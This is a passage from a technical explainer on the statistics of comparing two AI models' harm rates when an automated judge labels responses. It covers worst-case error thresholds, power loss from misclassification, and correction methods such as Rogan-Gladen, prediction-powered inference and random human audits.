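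| Only A flagged | 60 | false alarm in A | neither harmful | one fewer |

Each of these errors narrows the gap of 30 by one. Errors in the first two rows have a larger effect because they also add a discordant pair, which increases the variation that chance could produce. After k such errors, the statistic is (30 − k)² / (90 + k). Ten errors reduce it to 4.0, which is still significant, and eleven reduce it to 3.57, which is not. The minimal alteration number is therefore 11, and the warning accuracy is 1,989/2,000, or 99.45%. If all the errors were in the last two rows, it would take 13 to make the result non-significant. The exact version of McNemar's test is slightly stricter, and under it ten errors in the first two rows are enough.

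Pairing modestly raises the number of errors needed to reverse the result, from 8 to 11. It helps only to the extent that conversations flagged under one model also tend to be flagged under the other. If flags fell independently within pairs, only about four pairs would have two flags, instead of 20. With the same totals, the statistic would then be 7.4, and eight errors would reverse the result, as in the unpaired design.

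The sensitivity weights are less useful here than in the unpaired example. All eleven errors could be missed harms in B, in pairs where the judge flagged neither response, or they could equally be false alarms in A, in the 20 pairs where it flagged both. The weight on missed harms in B can therefore be anything from 0 to 1, and the solver returns whichever solution it happens to reach. An evaluator who used the reported weights to decide which labels people should check could neglect an equally dangerous kind of error. As in the unpaired example, it is safer to check for both kinds.

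### The weak null

The same program works for the weak null, that the average effect is zero. The objective stays as it is, and the condition becomes

(difference in means)² ≤ 3.84 × Neyman's variance estimate,

with both sides again calculated from the candidate labels. In a stratified experiment, the difference in means is an average over the groups, weighted by their size. The condition is still quadratic in the unknowns, so both remedies carry over.

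The answer is the same for the unpaired running example. Seven missed harms in B leave the statistic at 4.15 and eight reduce it to 3.77, which are almost the same values as under the sharp null.

Pairs need a different variance estimate, because Neyman's formula uses the spread of outcomes within each arm of each group, and each arm of a pair has only one response. *Randomization Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Composite Null Hypotheses With Binary Outcomes* (Fogarty, Shi and colleagues, 2017) develops methods for matched studies and for *composite* hypotheses, which, like the weak null, are compatible with many patterns of individual effects. Heng and Shaw refer to this work for groups in which one arm has a single unit. A simpler standard estimate uses the spread of the 1,000 differences between B's label and A's. With that estimate, the statistic is 4.01 with ten errors and 3.58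 with eleven, so the threshold is again 99.45%.

### The floor under the threshold

In the worst case, some judges are not accurate enough however large the study is, even though a larger study makes a given difference more significant.

Suppose that the two arms are equal, with N/2 responses each, and that the judged rates differ by d. The flag counts then differ by dN/2. Each well-placed error closes this gap by one, so dN/2 errors make the two arms identical, and no test can find a difference between identical arms. The minimal alteration number is therefore at most about dN/2, whatever the size of the study. As a share of the N labels this is d/2, so

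warning accuracy ≥ 1 − d/2, up to rounding.

For a gap of three percentage points the floor is 98.5%. It applies to pairs too, since 30 errors among 2,000 labels would also equalize the paired example. The actual threshold is higher than the floor because the difference stops being significant before it disappears. With flag rates of 8% and 5% and equal arms, the unpaired test gives these values:

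| Conversations | Fewest errors that reverse the verdict | Warning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8 | 99.60% |
| 20,000 | 227 | 98.87% |
| 200,000 | 2,764 | 98.62% |
| 2,000,000 | 29,250 | 98.54% |

The first tenfold increase in data lowers the threshold by about 0.7 points, and the next two together lower it by about 0.3. More data can rule out chance as the explanation for the three-point gap, but it can't rule out labeling errors. If 1.5% of the labels may be wrong in the least favorable places, errors could account for the whole gap at any sample size.

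### Unequal arms

Developers often test a new model on a small share of conversations. This raises the threshold, because each label in the smaller arm has more effect on that arm's rate. One wrong label changes the rate by 0.1 points in an arm of 1,000 responses and by a full point in an arm of 100. The number of wrong labels needed to close a gap of d is d times the size of the smaller arm, so if that arm holds a share s of all responses, the threshold is 1 − s × d. If B gets a tenth of the conversations, the threshold for a three-point gap is 99.7%.

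In a study of 20,000 conversations where B answers 2,000 and the flag rates are again 8% and 5%, the difference is highly significant (z = −4.8). But 36 missed harms in B would be enough to make it non-significant, so the warning accuracy is 99.8%. If the conversations were split evenly, it would take 227 missed harms.

In a stratified experiment, the same imbalance can occur inside each group even if the two arms are the same size overall. In a group of n conversations with m assigned to B, an error in one of B's labels changes the Mantel-Haenszel statistic's distance from its expected value by (n − m)/n, and an error in one of A's changes it by m/n. If B has 10 conversations in a group and A has 40, an error in B has four times the effect of one in A. In the worst case, the errors fall in the groups where they have the most effect.

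### Thresholds in simulated experiments

Heng and Shaw tested the method on two kinds of simulated experiment. The first had 40 or 200 large groups, with 10 to 40 units in each arm of each group. The second had 400 or 2,000 small groups, with one unit in one arm and one to seven in the other. Both kinds averaged 2,000 units with the smaller number of groups and 10,000 with the larger. For each kind and size, they ran 1,000 simulations at each of nine pairs of positive rates, 36,000 in total, and excluded 107 in which the difference was not significant.

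The table gives average warning accuracies for about 10,000 units under the sharp null. For comparison, the equal-arms column shows a separate calculation for a single group of 10,000 units.

| Positive rates | Floor for equal arms | Equal arms, one group | Large groups | Small groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

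The thresholds for large groups are well above the equal-arms values, and those for small groups are higher still, probably because the arms are unequal. A small group can have one unit in one arm and as many as seven in the other. With a one-to-seven split, an error on the single unit counts seven times as much as an error on any of the others.

Another set of simulations, for the weak null, supports this explanation and shows that small groups are not a problem in themselves. It included small groups with two or three units in each arm, so the arms were nearly balanced. At 10,000 units, the thresholds were 0.97, 0.89 and 0.80, slightly lower than the 0.98, 0.91 and 0.83 for large groups under the same null.

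Increasing the number of units from 2,000 to 10,000 never lowered an average threshold by more than 0.01, as expected if the thresholds were already close to their floors. The gap between the rates had a much larger effect. The lowest threshold in the sharp-null simulations, 0.74, came from rates of 0.9 and 0.2.

The kind of error that dominated the worst case depended on how common positive outcomes were. With rates of 0.3 and 0.4 in large groups, about two thirds of the errors were missed positives in the arm with the lower rate. With 0.6 and 0.9, about three quarters were false positives in the arm with the higher rate. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is greatest when half the units are positive, so the most damaging errors push the overall rate toward one half. Safety evaluations usually have rates far below one half, so missed harms in B matter most in the running example.

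The calculation is fast enough to be practical. With the Gurobi solver on a laptop with 4 GB of memory, the average run took about 0.2 seconds for large groups with 2,000 units and about 4 seconds for those with 10,000. Small groups took between 1 and 9 seconds. Only five of the 35,893 significant experiments exceeded the 100-second limit.

### Planning a comparison

An evaluator would ideally know the threshold before paying for thousands of responses. The 2022 preprint included a planning version of the warning accuracy, called *design accuracy*, which Heng and Shaw dropped from the 2025 revision. A rough forecast needs only the expected flag rates and the sizes of the arms:

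warning accuracy ≈ 1 − s × (d − 1.96 × SE),

where s is the smaller arm's share of the responses, d the expected gap and SE its standard error under the null hypothesis. The part in parentheses is the amount of the gap that errors must close before chance could explain the rest. For the running example the formula gives 1 − 0.5 × (0.030 − 0.0216), or 99.6%. It works for one group of conversations with reasonably large counts. Stratified designs with uneven groups will have higher thresholds.

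The threshold is high when harms are rare. With equal arms, it falls to 95% only if the gap between the flag rates is more than ten points, and the gap can't exceed the higher flag rate. If the judge flags 8% of A's responses, the threshold is at least 96% no matter how safe B is. Even if the judge flagged none of B's 1,000 responses, 58 missed harms among them would make the difference non-significant, so the threshold would be 97.1%. A judge with 95% accuracy, about the best in the audits described earlier, would fall below that.

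## The random-error view: a judge better than chance is enough, given more data

The warning accuracy guards against errors that fall wherever they do the most damage. Older work in medical statistics makes a milder assumption, that errors occur at the same rates in both groups. It goes back to Irwin Bross's *Misclassification in 2 × 2 Tables* (1954), which examined how wrong classifications affect the conclusions of significance tests. There is almost no room for error in recording whether a patient lived or died, but there is plenty with some other outcomes. Researchers running a large mental-health survey, for example, can rarely afford a psychiatric diagnosis for every respondent, so they may sort people by whether their questionnaire score passes a cut-off. An automated judge is a similar substitute for an expensive human reading.

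If the judge's error rates are the same for both variants, the test's false positive rate stays at or below 5%, however inaccurate the judge is. The errors only make real differences harder to detect, and more data can make up for that as long as the judge is better than chance.

### Why the test stays exact

*Testing independence in two-way contingency tables with data subject to misclassification* (Assakul and Proctor, 1967) showed that errors in the outcome leave the chi-square test's probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis unchanged if they are independent of the group, and change it otherwise. For a randomized experiment, the argument takes four steps and needs no sampling assumptions.

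1. Under the sharp null for *harm*, each conversation has a single true label, whichever variant answers.
2. Suppose that the judge's probability of flagging a response depends on the true label, and perhaps on the conversation, but not on the variant. Each conversation then has a single probability of drawing a flag.
3. Chance could therefore settle all 2,000 flags before the random assignment. The assignment decides only which flags count towards A and which towards B.
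4. With the flags fixed and the assignment random, the randomization test is exact. This is true for every set of flags that step 3 could produce, so it is also true on average over all of them.

The argument does not depend on the judge's accuracy. Even a judge that ignored the text and flagged responses at random would give a valid but useless test.

The errors do not have to be independent either. The judge's standard could drift during a long labelling run without harming the test, as long as the order of the responses is unrelated to the variant. If the judge labels all of A's responses before B's, the drift shows up as a difference between the variants. Shuffling the responses prevents this and has no downside.

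The argument assumes that true harm is the same under both variants in every conversation, which is the sharp null itself, and that the judge's flags do not depend on other differences in the text. Two models almost never write the same response, so the second condition can easily fail. If B repeats a dangerous request before declining it, and the judge flags the repetition, the flag rates differ even though harm is the same. Hiding the variant's name from the judge would not prevent this.

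Lee (2011), in *Fisher's Exact Test for Misclassified Data*, correctly notes that the test's p-value does not depend on sensitivity or specificity, since it is computed from the judged labels alone. But this conclusion overlooks the second condition. Lee's formulas give each group its own error rates, and if those rates differ, a small p-value is no longer evidence about the true outcomes. When harms are rare, the main concern is unequal false-positive rates. In medical screening, *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference Between Two Proportions* traced most of the bias to false-positive rates, particularly the difference between the two groups' rates.

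### How much of the difference survives

If a share h of a variant's responses is harmful, the judge flags some of them correctly and some safe responses by mistake. The expected flag rate is

sensitivity × h + (1 − specificity) × (1 − h) = (1 − specificity) + J × h.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same equation for automated judges. The first term on the right is the false-alarm rate. It is the same for both variants, so it drops out when one flag rate is subtracted from the other:

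judged difference = J × true difference.

*Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, 1968) gives this formula for comparing disease rates in two populations. The measured difference shrinks because the label is yes-or-no. A judge can mislabel a harmful response only as safe and a safe one only as harmful, so its errors pull the two groups' measured rates towards each other.

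Suppose that the judge in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97 on both variants, so that J is 0.82. The flag rates of 8% and 5% then correspond to true harm rates of (0.08 − 0.03)/0.82 = 6.1% for A and (0.05 − 0.03)/0.82 = 2.4% for B. The expected counts are:

| | Variant A | Variant B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 52 | 21 | 73 |
| Harmful, missed | 9 | 4 | 13 |
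| Safe, flagged | 28 | 29 | 57 |
| Safe, passed | 911 | 946 | 1,857 |

About 70 labels are wrong, so the judge is 96.5% accurate, well below the worst-case threshold of 99.6%. The test is still valid, and the true gap of 3.7 points is larger than the judged gap of 3 points. The 57 false alarms are split almost equally between the two variants, so they barely change the gap.

The judge's errors distort ratios more than differences. A is truly 2.5 times as harmful as B, but the judge flags it only 1.6 times as often. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) gives a more extreme case from a trial of sildenafil. A questionnaire with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.88 classified 48% of men on the drug and 14% on placebo as having normal erectile function after 12 weeks. Adjusting for the errors changed these figures to 43%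 and 2%. The difference grew from 34 points to about 40, while the ratio rose from 3.5 to almost 19, because most of the apparent successes on placebo were false positives. With perfect specificity, the ratio would have been unbiased at any sensitivity.

Gullen and colleagues were reassured that, under the formula, the apparent difference is never larger than the true one and has the right sign as long as each error rate is below one half. But the formula describes averages, so it does not support their further inference that a significant result from the judged labels implies a significant result from the true ones. They themselves warn that chance can make an observed difference larger than the true one.

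The test limits how often false differences are declared over many studies, but its verdict in any particular study may differ from the one the true labels would give. Suppose that we use the running example's judge, that the overall harm rate is about the same as in that example, and that A and B are equally harmful in every conversation. The judged labels and the true labels would each produce a significant difference in 5% of studies, but only about three in ten of the studies that are significant with the judged labels would also be significant with the true labels. The judge is still good enough under the random-error view, which only requires that the procedure not declare too many false differences, although it fails under the worst-case view because label errors could have changed the verdict.

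### The cost in conversations

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, the number of conversations needed in each arm is approximately

7.85 × [p(A)(1 − p(A)) + p(B)(1 − p(B))] / (p(A) − p(B))²,

where p(A) and p(B) are the expected rates, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². With the true rates of 6.1% and 2.4%, the answer is about 475. With the flag rates of 8% and 5%, it is about 1,056, or 2.2 times as many. The running example's 1,000 conversations per arm give it a power of 78%, compared with 98% if people had labelled everything correctly.

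The increase has two causes. The difference in flag rates is only J = 0.82 times the difference in harm rates, and because the formula divides by the square of the difference, the study needs 1/0.82² = 1.49 times as many conversations. False alarms also raise both flag rates, which makes the flags vary more than the harms and happens to multiply the number by another 1.49.

False alarms also lower J, so when harm is this rare they account for most of the total increase in sample size. The study would need about 564 conversations per arm with a judge that missed 15% of harms but never raised a false alarm, and about 823 with one that caught every harm but flagged 3% of safe responses.

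If the judges in the audits described earlier had the same error rates in this study, and those rates were equal for both variants, they would need the following sample sizes to detect the same true difference.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Conversations per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 475 |
| Running example | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 1,056 |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, without memory | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 | about 1,100 |
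| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.82 | about 2,800 |
| Collot and colleagues, more specific judge | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.49 | about 4,400 |
| Collot and colleagues, more sensitive judge | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.61 | about 4,600 |
| *Structured Visual Narratives*, harmless prompts | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.34 | about 18,000 |

The second and fourth rows have the same J, but the judge with more false alarms needs 2.7 times as many conversations. A judge barely better than chance, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.55, would need about 290,000 conversations per arm. Being better than chance is therefore enough in principle, but a weak judge may need too many conversations to be practical.

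If harmful outcomes are common, false alarms add little variance, and the judge's errors multiply the data needed by about 1/J². Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, considered an automated text classifier for a randomized trial with 2,512 hospital patients. The outcome was whether clinicians had recorded a discussion of the patient's goals of care, which they expected for about a third of the control group. The classifier had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 89.2%, so J was 0.72. Its errors raised the smallest difference that the trial could detect with 80% power from 5.4 to 7.6 percentage points. Because the sample size needed varies with the inverse square of that difference, this is like losing about half the patients, which is close to the 1.9-fold increase in data given by 1/J².

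As a compromise, the classifier screened 2.64 million passages and people read only the 0.8% that it scored highest. Reading everything would have taken an estimated 3,000 hours. To the extent that the readers are right, their check removes false alarms and leaves only the classifier's misses. In the running example, this would cut the study from 1,056 conversations per arm to 564, and people would read only about 73 flagged responses. For rare harms, this is probably the improvement that takes the least work.

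If an evaluator doesn't collect more data or improve the labels, a larger share of the significant results will be false. The test remains valid, since it still rejects 5% of true null hypotheses, but it finds fewer real differences. *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* makes this point for errors in recording what people were exposed to. Suppose that one in ten comparisons involves a true difference like the one in the running example, and the rest involve none. With 1,000 conversations per arm, the share of significant results that are false would be 31% with perfect labels, 37% with the running example's judge, and 82% with the weakest judge in the table.

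These calculations also depend heavily on the error rates being equal for both variants. Quade, Lachenbruch and colleagues (1980) warned in *Effects of misclassifications on statistical inferences in epidemiology* that power may change dramatically if sensitivity and specificity vary even slightly with the rate of disease. If the running example's judge had a specificity of 0.96 on B instead of 0.97, power would drop from 78% to 43%.

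### Matched pairs

McNemar's test stays exact under the same conditions. If the true labels within each pair are identical and the judge treats both variants alike, every discordant pair comes from a judging error that is equally likely to favor either variant, as the test assumes. *A Reinterpretation and Extension of McNemar's Test* (Dayton, 2023) builds a model on a similar idea, with consistent responders and a single underlying error rate.

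The loss of power can be much greater than in the unpaired design, because McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs and false alarms create many of them. Suppose that B never causes harm where A would not. Of 1,000 pairs, about 24 are truly harmful under both variants, 37 only under A, none only under B, and 939 under neither. If the running example's judge errs independently on the two responses in a pair, the expected discordant pairs are:

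| True pattern | Number of pairs | Judge flags only A | Judge flags only B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both harmful | 24.4 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Only A harmful | 36.6 | 30.2 | 0.2 |
| Neither harmful | 939.0 | 27.3 | 27.3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60.6 | 30.6 |

These totals are almost the same as the 60 and 30 in the earlier paired example. Here, all 30 pairs flagged only for B are judging errors, though an evaluator would naturally read them as new failures that B introduced.

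False alarms remove most of the benefit of pairing. Pairing would raise the test statistic from 16.4 to 36.6 with the true labels, but raises it only from 7.4 to 9.9 with the judged labels. For 80% power, the judged labels increase the number of pairs needed from about 210 to about 790, a factor of 3.7, compared with a factor of 2.2 for the unpaired design.

Errors do less harm when the judge makes them on both responses in a pair. If an alarming word in the user's request makes the judge flag both responses, the pair is concordant and doesn't affect the test. An evaluator could therefore improve a paired comparison by making the judge more consistent within pairs, even if its overall error rate stayed the same.

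### Showing that B is no worse

Developers often want to show that a new model, B, is no worse than the old one. They usually use a *non-inferiority* test, which sets a margin, such as 2 points, and accepts B if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase in harm lies below it. This test can wrongly accept B even if the judge has the same error rates on both models, because those errors multiply the true difference by J. A difference of zero stays zero, but a true increase of 2 points is measured as less than 2 and so falls below the margin.

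Suppose 4% of A's responses and 6% of B's are harmful, which puts B exactly at the margin. A valid test should accept B in at most 2.5% of studies. With the running example's judge, the expected gap in flag rates is only 1.64 points, so the test would accept B in about 5% of studies with 1,000 conversations per arm, 17% with 10,000 and 88% with 100,000. More data makes the problem worse because the test estimates the wrong difference more precisely. *Imprecision in tuberculosis infection outcomes* (2026) describes a similar problem in simulated vaccine trials, where imperfect infection tests can inflate the chance of declaring a new vaccine non-inferior. Multiplying the margin by J would correct the safety comparison, but the evaluator would have to know J.

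### When the judge is better on some prompts than on others

The proof of validity allowed the judge's error rates to vary between conversations. That variation causes problems when testing the weak null hypothesis that the average effect is zero.

Let f be the judge's false-alarm rate in one conversation and J its Youden's J there. The expected flag is f if the response is safe and f + J if it is harmful. Switching from A to B therefore changes the expected flag by J times the true effect in that conversation, and f cancels. Averaged over all conversations,

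judged effect = average of (J × effect) = average J × average effect + covariance of J and effect.

If J is the same on every prompt, or unrelated to the effects, the covariance between J and the effects is zero, and an average effect of zero still looks like zero. If J varies with the effects, the judge can show a difference between two models that are equally harmful overall. This can happen, for example, when B is 4 points more harmful than A on half of the prompts and 4 points less harmful on the other half.

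| | True effect of B | J | Judged effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the prompts | +4.0 | 0.9 | +3.6 |
| Second half of the prompts | −4.0 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| Average | 0 | 0.7 | +0.8 |

B looks 0.8 points more harmful, although it isn't, and more data again makes a false finding more likely. If the flag rates average about 6.5%, as in the running example, and the models' responses are fresh random draws, the difference would be statistically significant in about 11% of studies with 2,000 conversations, 63% with 20,000 and practically all with 200,000.

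The judged effect can have the wrong sign. If B were 6 points less harmful on the second half, it would be one point less harmful on average, but its judged effect would be +0.3. The sign, which Gullen and colleagues considered safe, can be trusted only if the error rates are the same throughout the sample or B's effects all go in the same direction.

These examples are consistent with the proof because the sharp null is false in them. The test correctly detects that the choice of variant matters in some conversations, but it gives the wrong impression of which model is more harmful overall.

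The conditions for this failure do occur in practice. New models often have mixed effects, and *Who Judges the Judges?* found a judge whose disagreement with the reference labels varied widely between harm categories. Medical data show similar variation. In an analysis of heart attacks, Hochstedler (2023) estimated a sensitivity of 76.3% and a specificity of 94.4% for men, compared with 59.1% and 97.1% for women. J is therefore 0.71 for men and 0.56 for women.

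If a developer used the judge to train B, training would tend to remove the harms that the judge detects and leave the others, so B would improve most where J is high. The covariance would then be negative, and B would look safer than it is.

Reporting results separately by type of request would at least reveal the warning sign of effects in opposite directions, but the sizes of those effects would still be distorted. *The effect of misclassification in the presence of covariates* (1980) makes the related point that errors in recording exposures tend to distort how much an association varies between subgroups, even when the errors are unbiased. To recover the true average in the table, the evaluator would have to divide +3.6 by 0.9 and −2.0 by 0.5, which requires an estimate of J for each half of the prompts.

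## The correction view: measure the judge's errors with human labels and adjust

To estimate J, an evaluator needs true labels for at least some responses, which in practice means that people have to read and label them. The evaluator can then compare the human labels in this *calibration set* with the judge's and adjust the judged harm rates. On this view, measuring the judge's errors matters more than having few of them. The judge that passed B's calm-toned harmful advice was 98.5% accurate and still produced a difference that did not exist. Even a much less accurate judge does not lead to a false difference if the evaluator can subtract its errors.

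All the correction methods treat the human labels as true. They differ in what they carry over from the calibration set to the other responses, and so in what they assume about the judge.

### Solving for the harm rate

The oldest correction comes from medical screening, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978. It starts from the equation for the expected flag rate, (1 − specificity) + J × harm rate, and solves it for the harm rate:

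harm rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / J.

This is how flag rates of 8% and 5% became harm rates of 6.1% and 2.4% in the running example. There, the judge's sensitivity of 0.85 and specificity of 0.97 were simply given. Lee and colleagues recommend the same formula for automated judges, with both rates estimated from a calibration set. The estimates add uncertainty, and the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

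[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − h)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + h² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / J².

Here p is the flag rate among n judged responses, h is the harm rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and harmful responses in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with error rates of 10% and 30%, 1,000 judged responses and 200 human labels. Confidence intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the errors canceled out. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

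The method assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the calibration set as on the responses under evaluation. The two sets can have different harm rates, so the evaluator can add harmful examples to the calibration set. In the running example, the variance is smallest when the calibration set contains about twice the natural share of harmful responses. But if the added examples come from an older model or a collection of deliberate attacks, the judge may well have different error rates on them.

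A larger problem is that the corrected estimate can be noisier than one that ignores the judge. Suppose people label 300 separate responses from each variant to estimate the judge's error rates for that variant. The corrected difference between A and B then has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. Estimating the difference directly from the 600 human labels, without the judge, would give a standard error of 1.6 points.

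Lee and colleagues work out when the judge helps. Even with unlimited judged responses, the corrected rate is more precise than the human labels alone only if

h(1 − h) > [ (1 − h) × specificity × (1 − specificity) + h × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ] / J².

This is true of the running example's judge at harm rates between 5.4% and 80%. Variant A's rate of 6.1% is barely inside that range, and variant B's rate of 2.4% is well below it. A judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal needs at least 85.4% on both, and at 85.4% it helps only if about half the responses are harmful. Lee and colleagues tested seven current judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

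### Subtracting the average error

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes a simpler correction. It never estimates sensitivity or specificity. It measures how much the judge overstates harm on average and subtracts that amount:

corrected rate = judged rate − average of (judged label − human label) in the calibration set.

In the running example, the judge would on average raise 8.5 false alarms and miss 2.7 harms among 300 of A's responses, so it overstates harm by 5.7 responses, or 1.9 percentage points. Subtracting 1.9 points from the judged rate of 8.0% gives a corrected rate of 6.1%. For B, the judge overstates harm by 2.6 points, so the judged 5.0% becomes 2.4%.

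The method assumes that the judge's average error is the same in the calibration set as in the responses being evaluated. This holds on average if the calibration set is a random sample of those responses. It can fail if the calibration set includes extra harmful examples, because the average error depends on how many responses are harmful. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the rate of positive labels differs between the calibration set and the evaluated responses, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction does not.

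In return, it is more precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that it has lower variance in large samples than the Rogan-Gladen correction whenever the judge is imperfect but better than chance. One reason is that it doesn't divide by J. Another is that the Rogan-Gladen formula uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, although a random sample of them also contains direct information about the harm rate.

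A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's labels by a weight, λ, before making the correction. Setting λ = 1 gives the method above, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The best value depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. For yes-or-no labels, Chen and colleagues show that PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance that any standard method can achieve in large samples. In their simulations, its intervals were 35–55% narrower than those with λ = 1. When the judge had 60% sensitivity and specificity, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

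They also tried the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 10% of the votes for calibration. The average 90% interval for the win rate was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction. The judges, whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46, did not appear to add precision even with PPI++. By the textbook formula, the 41 to 49 human votes in each calibration set would alone give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide.

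### Certifying one model

Sometimes a developer wants to show that a model's harm rate is below a fixed limit α, without comparing it with another model. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *Noisy but Valid*. The null hypothesis is that the harm rate is at or above α, and rejecting that hypothesis certifies the model.

The test first translates the limit on harm into a limit on flags, α′ = (1 − specificity) + J × α. It then lowers this limit to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the judge. At the 5% level, the model passes if its flag rate is below

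α′ − 1.645 × √[ α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ ].

The last two terms under the root shrink as the calibration set grows, so the test becomes stricter when human labels are scarce.

Suppose a developer wants to certify that B's harm rate is below 5%, which corresponds to a flag rate of 7.1%. B's measured flag rate is 5.0%. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, B would pass, because any flag rate below 5.8% would be enough. With error rates estimated from 300 human labels, 7 of them harmful, the threshold falls to 4.8% and B fails. Feng and colleagues call this loss of power the "oracle gap".

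The 300 human labels would have been enough without the judge. Seven harmful responses in 300 is 2.3%, and a direct test certifies anything below 2.9%. Feng and colleagues prove that in large samples their test is more powerful than the direct one only if

J² > [ α² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/h + (1 − α)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/(1 − h) ] / [ h(1 − h) ].

For B, the right side is about 1.7 and J² is 0.67. Their simulations used a limit of 25%, where a judge is much more likely to help.

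The test assumes that the judge is better than chance and that its error rates are the same on the human-labelled and judge-labelled responses. Feng and colleagues call its protection against false certification a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem allows the false certification rate to exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks as the samples grow. That excess may matter with only seven harmful responses to estimate sensitivity, and they acknowledge that the approximation can be poor when failures are rare.

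In their experiments, prediction-powered tests usually had more power than theirs, but neither matched a test that used known error rates for the judge. They argue that modelling the judge explicitly is still worthwhile because it helps a developer choose between judges. Prior knowledge can close part of the gap in power, for example if the developer is confident that the judge's sensitivity lies within a certain range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops this idea by estimating the harm rate and the judge's error rates together, with limits on how bad the judge can be.

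### A random audit within the experiment

The methods described so far treat responses as random draws from a larger population. A randomized comparison doesn't need that assumption if the calibration set comes from the experiment itself. *More power to you* (Mozer and Miratrix, 2023) develops such a method for education trials in which the outcome is a student's essay. Researchers in these trials often collect thousands of essays but can afford human scores for only some of them.

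Applied to the running example, the method has three steps.

1. The judge labels all 2,000 responses.
2. The evaluator chooses 300 responses from each variant at random, and people label them.
3. For each variant, the evaluator adds the average of (human label − judged label) in the audited responses to the judged rate for all 1,000. The difference between the two corrected rates estimates the effect of switching from A to B.

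The estimate is unbiased because of two randomizations. The audited responses are a random sample of B's 1,000, so their average human-minus-judge difference matches, on average, the difference across all 1,000. B's corrected rate therefore matches, on average, the rate people would have found by reading all 1,000. Conversations were also assigned to A or B at random, so that rate matches, on average, the rate B would have produced across all 2,000 conversations. The same is true for A.

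Neither step requires any assumption about the judge. Its errors may depend on the variant, the topic or the tone of the response, and no minimum accuracy is needed. In the earlier example, both variants caused 80 harms and the judge missed 30 of B's. The audit would on average find nine of those misses among 300 responses, which adds three percentage points to B's judged rate of 5% and removes the false difference.

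The evaluator has to measure the judge's errors on responses that weren't used to build it. If someone adjusts the judge's instructions until it agrees with the human labels, the judge will make fewer errors on the labeled responses than on the rest. Mozer and Miratrix train their scoring model on the human-scored essays, so they split those essays into five parts and score each part with a model trained on the other four. An evaluator who uses a fixed judge can skip this step.

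The variance of the estimated difference has two parts:

[Var(A) + Var(B)]/1,000 + (1 − 300/1,000) × [Var(error in A) + Var(error in B)]/300.

The first part is the uncertainty that would remain if people labelled every response. Var(A) and Var(B) are the variances of the true labels, 0.057 and 0.024, and together they contribute 0.000081. The second part comes from auditing only some of the responses. It depends on the variances of the human-minus-judge differences, 0.037 and 0.032, and contributes 0.000162. The total variance is 0.000243, so the standard error is 1.56 percentage points.

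Without the judge, the 300 human labels per variant would give a standard error of 1.64 points. The judge's 2,000 labels therefore improve the estimate about as much as 34 more human labels per variant would.

### Why the judge adds so little

A judge makes the estimated harm rate more precise when its errors vary less than the harms themselves. For B, the errors vary more, because the judge is wrong about 3.3% of B's responses and only 2.4% are harmful. A sample of 300 responses therefore gives a less precise estimate of the judge's average error than of the harm rate, and the correction raises the standard error of B's rate from 0.89 to 1.00 percentage points. For A, the correction lowers the standard error from 1.38 to 1.20 points, because A's responses are harmful more often (6.1%) than the judge is wrong about them (3.7%).

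Mozer and Miratrix express this with R², which is one minus the ratio of the error variance to the outcome variance. If people label a share s of the responses, the correction multiplies the variance by 1 − R²(1 − s). With an R² of 0.5, the variance falls by 37.5% if people score a quarter of the essays. But R² can be negative, and in the running example it is 0.35 for A and −0.36 for B.

Giving the judge less weight solves part of the problem. The best weights (λ) are 0.64 for A and 0.41 for B, which reduce the standard error of the difference to 1.35 points. The evaluator would have to estimate these weights from the few harmful responses in the audit, so the actual gain could be smaller.

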